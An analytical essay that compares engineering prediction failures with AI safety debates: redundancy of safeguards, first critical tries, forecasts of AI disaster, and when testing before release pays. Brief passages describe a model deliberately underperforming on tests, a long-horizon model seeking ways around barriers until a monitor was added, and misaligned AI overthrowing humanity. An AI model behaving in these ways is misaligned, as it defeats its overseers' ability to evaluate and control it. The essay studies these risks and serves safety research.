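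AI developers test their models before release, but situations can't be ranked on a single scale. A model that behaves well in a thousand difficult conversations may still misbehave in an easy one with some feature the testers never thought of.

Proof testing works better for what a system *can* do. If skilled testers give a model extra tools, time and help, and it still can't carry out a dangerous task, an ordinary user probably can't get it to do so either. The extra help corresponds to the extra load in a proof test. The inference fails if the testers have missed a better way of helping the model, or if the model deliberately underperforms.

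#### Redundancy

AI companies have adopted redundancy more openly than any other engineering method. Redundancy means having several protections, any one of which would be enough. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* borrows the idea from aerospace and nuclear power, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists redundant defences among the tools AI could take from other industries.

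Dung and Mai show how much the chance of every safeguard failing depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the probability is 10%.

Even a little overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose that each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, but that 1% of the time some shared condition defeats all ten. The probability of total failure is then

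0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

where 0.091 is the rate at which each safeguard fails on its own the rest of the time. That is one in a hundred, or a hundred million times the figure for independent safeguards.

Dung and Mai assessed seven methods of making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions in which they might fail. Three methods fit easily into the way companies now train models: learning from human ratings, learning from ratings by another AI system, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Two other methods appear to share fewer weaknesses: having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and adjusting the concepts a model represents internally. The only condition that clearly threatens both is that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations, but that condition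 threatens six of the seven methods.

The authors make clear that these ratings are their own judgements, not measurements. The ratings also aren't entirely consistent. The table shows a method called iterated amplification as having no weakness to deception or to collusion between AI systems, while the text says it may be prone to both. But the general concern fits the engineering record well, since several of the titanium teams made the same mistake about the loading pins.

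### One attempt or several?

Engineers can also recover from many bad predictions by trying again. Yudkowsky and the defenders of gradual deployment mainly disagree about whether AI developers can do the same.

Yudkowsky argues that humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligent AI, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to make a second. He compares this to spacecraft, which engineers can't bring back for repair. In the early 1990s, NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics almost exactly, had flown earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no chamber reproduced 11 months of weightlessness.

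A plan for fixing mistakes later can also fail. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AI systems, but he argues that any theory of how to survive an AI system that could kill everyone has to come from experiments on systems too weak to do so. Conditions will differ between the weaker systems and the dangerous one, and he expects the difference to be much larger than the one between NASA's laboratories and space.

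OpenAI has long taken a different approach. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed releasing less powerful versions first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, where developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. It adds that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive.

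OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. When OpenAI let some staff use it, it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models had stopped when they met a barrier, but this one kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

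This supports both sides. Limited release exposed a problem while it was still small enough to fix. But the tests had failed to predict how the model would behave once it could work for longer, and OpenAI could respond only because it could still switch the model off.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, takes a position between the two. He notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar situations where less is at stake. He therefore separates whether there is a first critical try from whether people can learn enough beforehand. He also thinks people have some choice over whether there is a first critical try, because developers and governments could try to ensure that no single AI system is ever powerful enough to take over, although he considers it harder to prevent many systems from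 having that power together.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made the related objection that everyone agrees some lessons will carry over from weaker systems, but the essay doesn't give the quantities needed to settle how much. Gradual progress doesn't settle the dispute either, because, as a commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* points out, developers still have to generalise from failures they can observe to one that nobody would survive.

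The engineering record gives both sides some evidence about how well lessons carry over to new conditions. Teams that had done well on the simpler steps of the helium tests still failed on the full one, and accuracy before the printed bar tore was a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. But with the thick concrete slab, a single test in the new conditions showed which of two design codes to trust. Gradual deployment provides such tests only as long as failures are survivable.

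The engineering record also doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said the company's account favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If experts can't reliably predict behaviour in new conditions, such evidence will seldom exist before release, even for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

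### Do forecasts of disaster deserve more trust?

The poor record of blind predictions in engineering is also a reason to doubt people who are sure that AI will end in disaster. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that humans will by default lose control of superhuman AI, and that this much is easy to predict (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025).

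People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting how it will come about. Every Sandia team could have said that the printed bar would break if the machine kept pulling. Loss of control of AI may be similarly predictable, with one force stronger than all the others, or it may be a close call, like the crack path in the titanium sheet. The reviewer for Lawfare considers the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI systems the right aims, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect.

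Yudkowsky would reply that ignorance makes failure more likely. A first attempt at something difficult needs many things to go right, and people who don't understand what they are building will get some of them wrong. This argument has some force, because if safety requires ten independent things, each 90% likely, the chance of getting them all is only 35%.

But the same arithmetic can make disaster look unlikely. Someone who gave each of Lawfare's three questions a 50% chance of turning out badly, and thought disaster required all three, would put its probability at 12.5%. The two calculations differ mainly in which outcome they assume requires every condition to be met. The engineering record doesn't show which assumption suits AI. The teams' shared errors were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic.

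Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject probabilities of extinction from AI altogether in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but AI has no such theory. The third is personal judgement, but people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero, lower by at least a factor of 100.

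A forecaster's past record can't settle who is right, they argue, because ordinary questions reveal almost nothing about how well someone judges rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability, and another who is equally good but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster's average Brier score is worse by only

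∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³ / 3

With ε = 0.01, that is about 0.0000003. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that detecting the difference would take around a trillion forecasts. That figure assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 would be enough. That is still far more than anyone will answer, so their conclusion still holds.

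Their scepticism could be more even-handed. They give several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might understate it because, they argue, people who want restrictions have the burden of proof, which is a political view rather than evidence about AI. They also say that anyone who must use the estimates should give more weight to the superforecasters' lower ones. But the superforecasters did worse than the specialists on the tournament's settled questions about AI capabilities. This doesn't show that the superforecasters were wrong about extinction, but it weakens the case for preferring their estimates.

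### Does uncertainty favour caution?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development and think restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if the future is so hard to predict, and whether a good policy shouldn't also help if the risk is high. The question is fair, and they defer the argument to a later essay.

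Uncertainty alone doesn't favour caution. Someone who thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% has the same expected loss as someone who is sure it is about 5%. But the higher estimate dominates the average, so a person who takes both seriously will act much more like someone who believes only the higher one. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this reasoning because a large enough possible loss can outweigh everything else, however poorly supported its probability is.

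Caution has a better justification when it buys information before an irreversible step. Suppose that a developer can release a system now or test it first. Releasing a safe system is worth 1, and the delay costs a share d of that. Releasing a dangerous one costs L. The chance that the system is dangerous is p, and the test catches a share q of dangerous systems without ever rejecting a safe one. Testing first is then better when

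p × q × L > (1 − p) × d

The table uses invented numbers and a delay that costs 5% of the benefit.

| Loss from releasing a dangerous system (L) | Share of dangerous systems the test catches (q) | Test first if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 4.8% |

With a loss of 100 and a test that catches at least a tenth of dangerous systems, an expert who puts the danger at 1% and another who puts it at 10% should both want the test, even though they disagree on the probability. But a poor test cancels out high stakes. If it catches only 1% of dangerous systems, the probability of danger needed to justify testing is as high as it would be for a perfect test and a loss a hundred times smaller.

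Structural engineers rarely face this difficulty, because they usually know which choice is cautious. If they are unsure how strong a slab is, they can add steel at modest cost. With AI, people disagree about which choice is cautious. A company that delays its own release may leave the lead to a less careful competitor, and a general pause would postpone whatever good the technology could do. In the calculation above, a delay without an informative test has a q of zero and only loses benefits. A delay becomes worthwhile if researchers use the time to develop tests whose results carry over to new conditions, or safeguards that don't all fail for the same reason.
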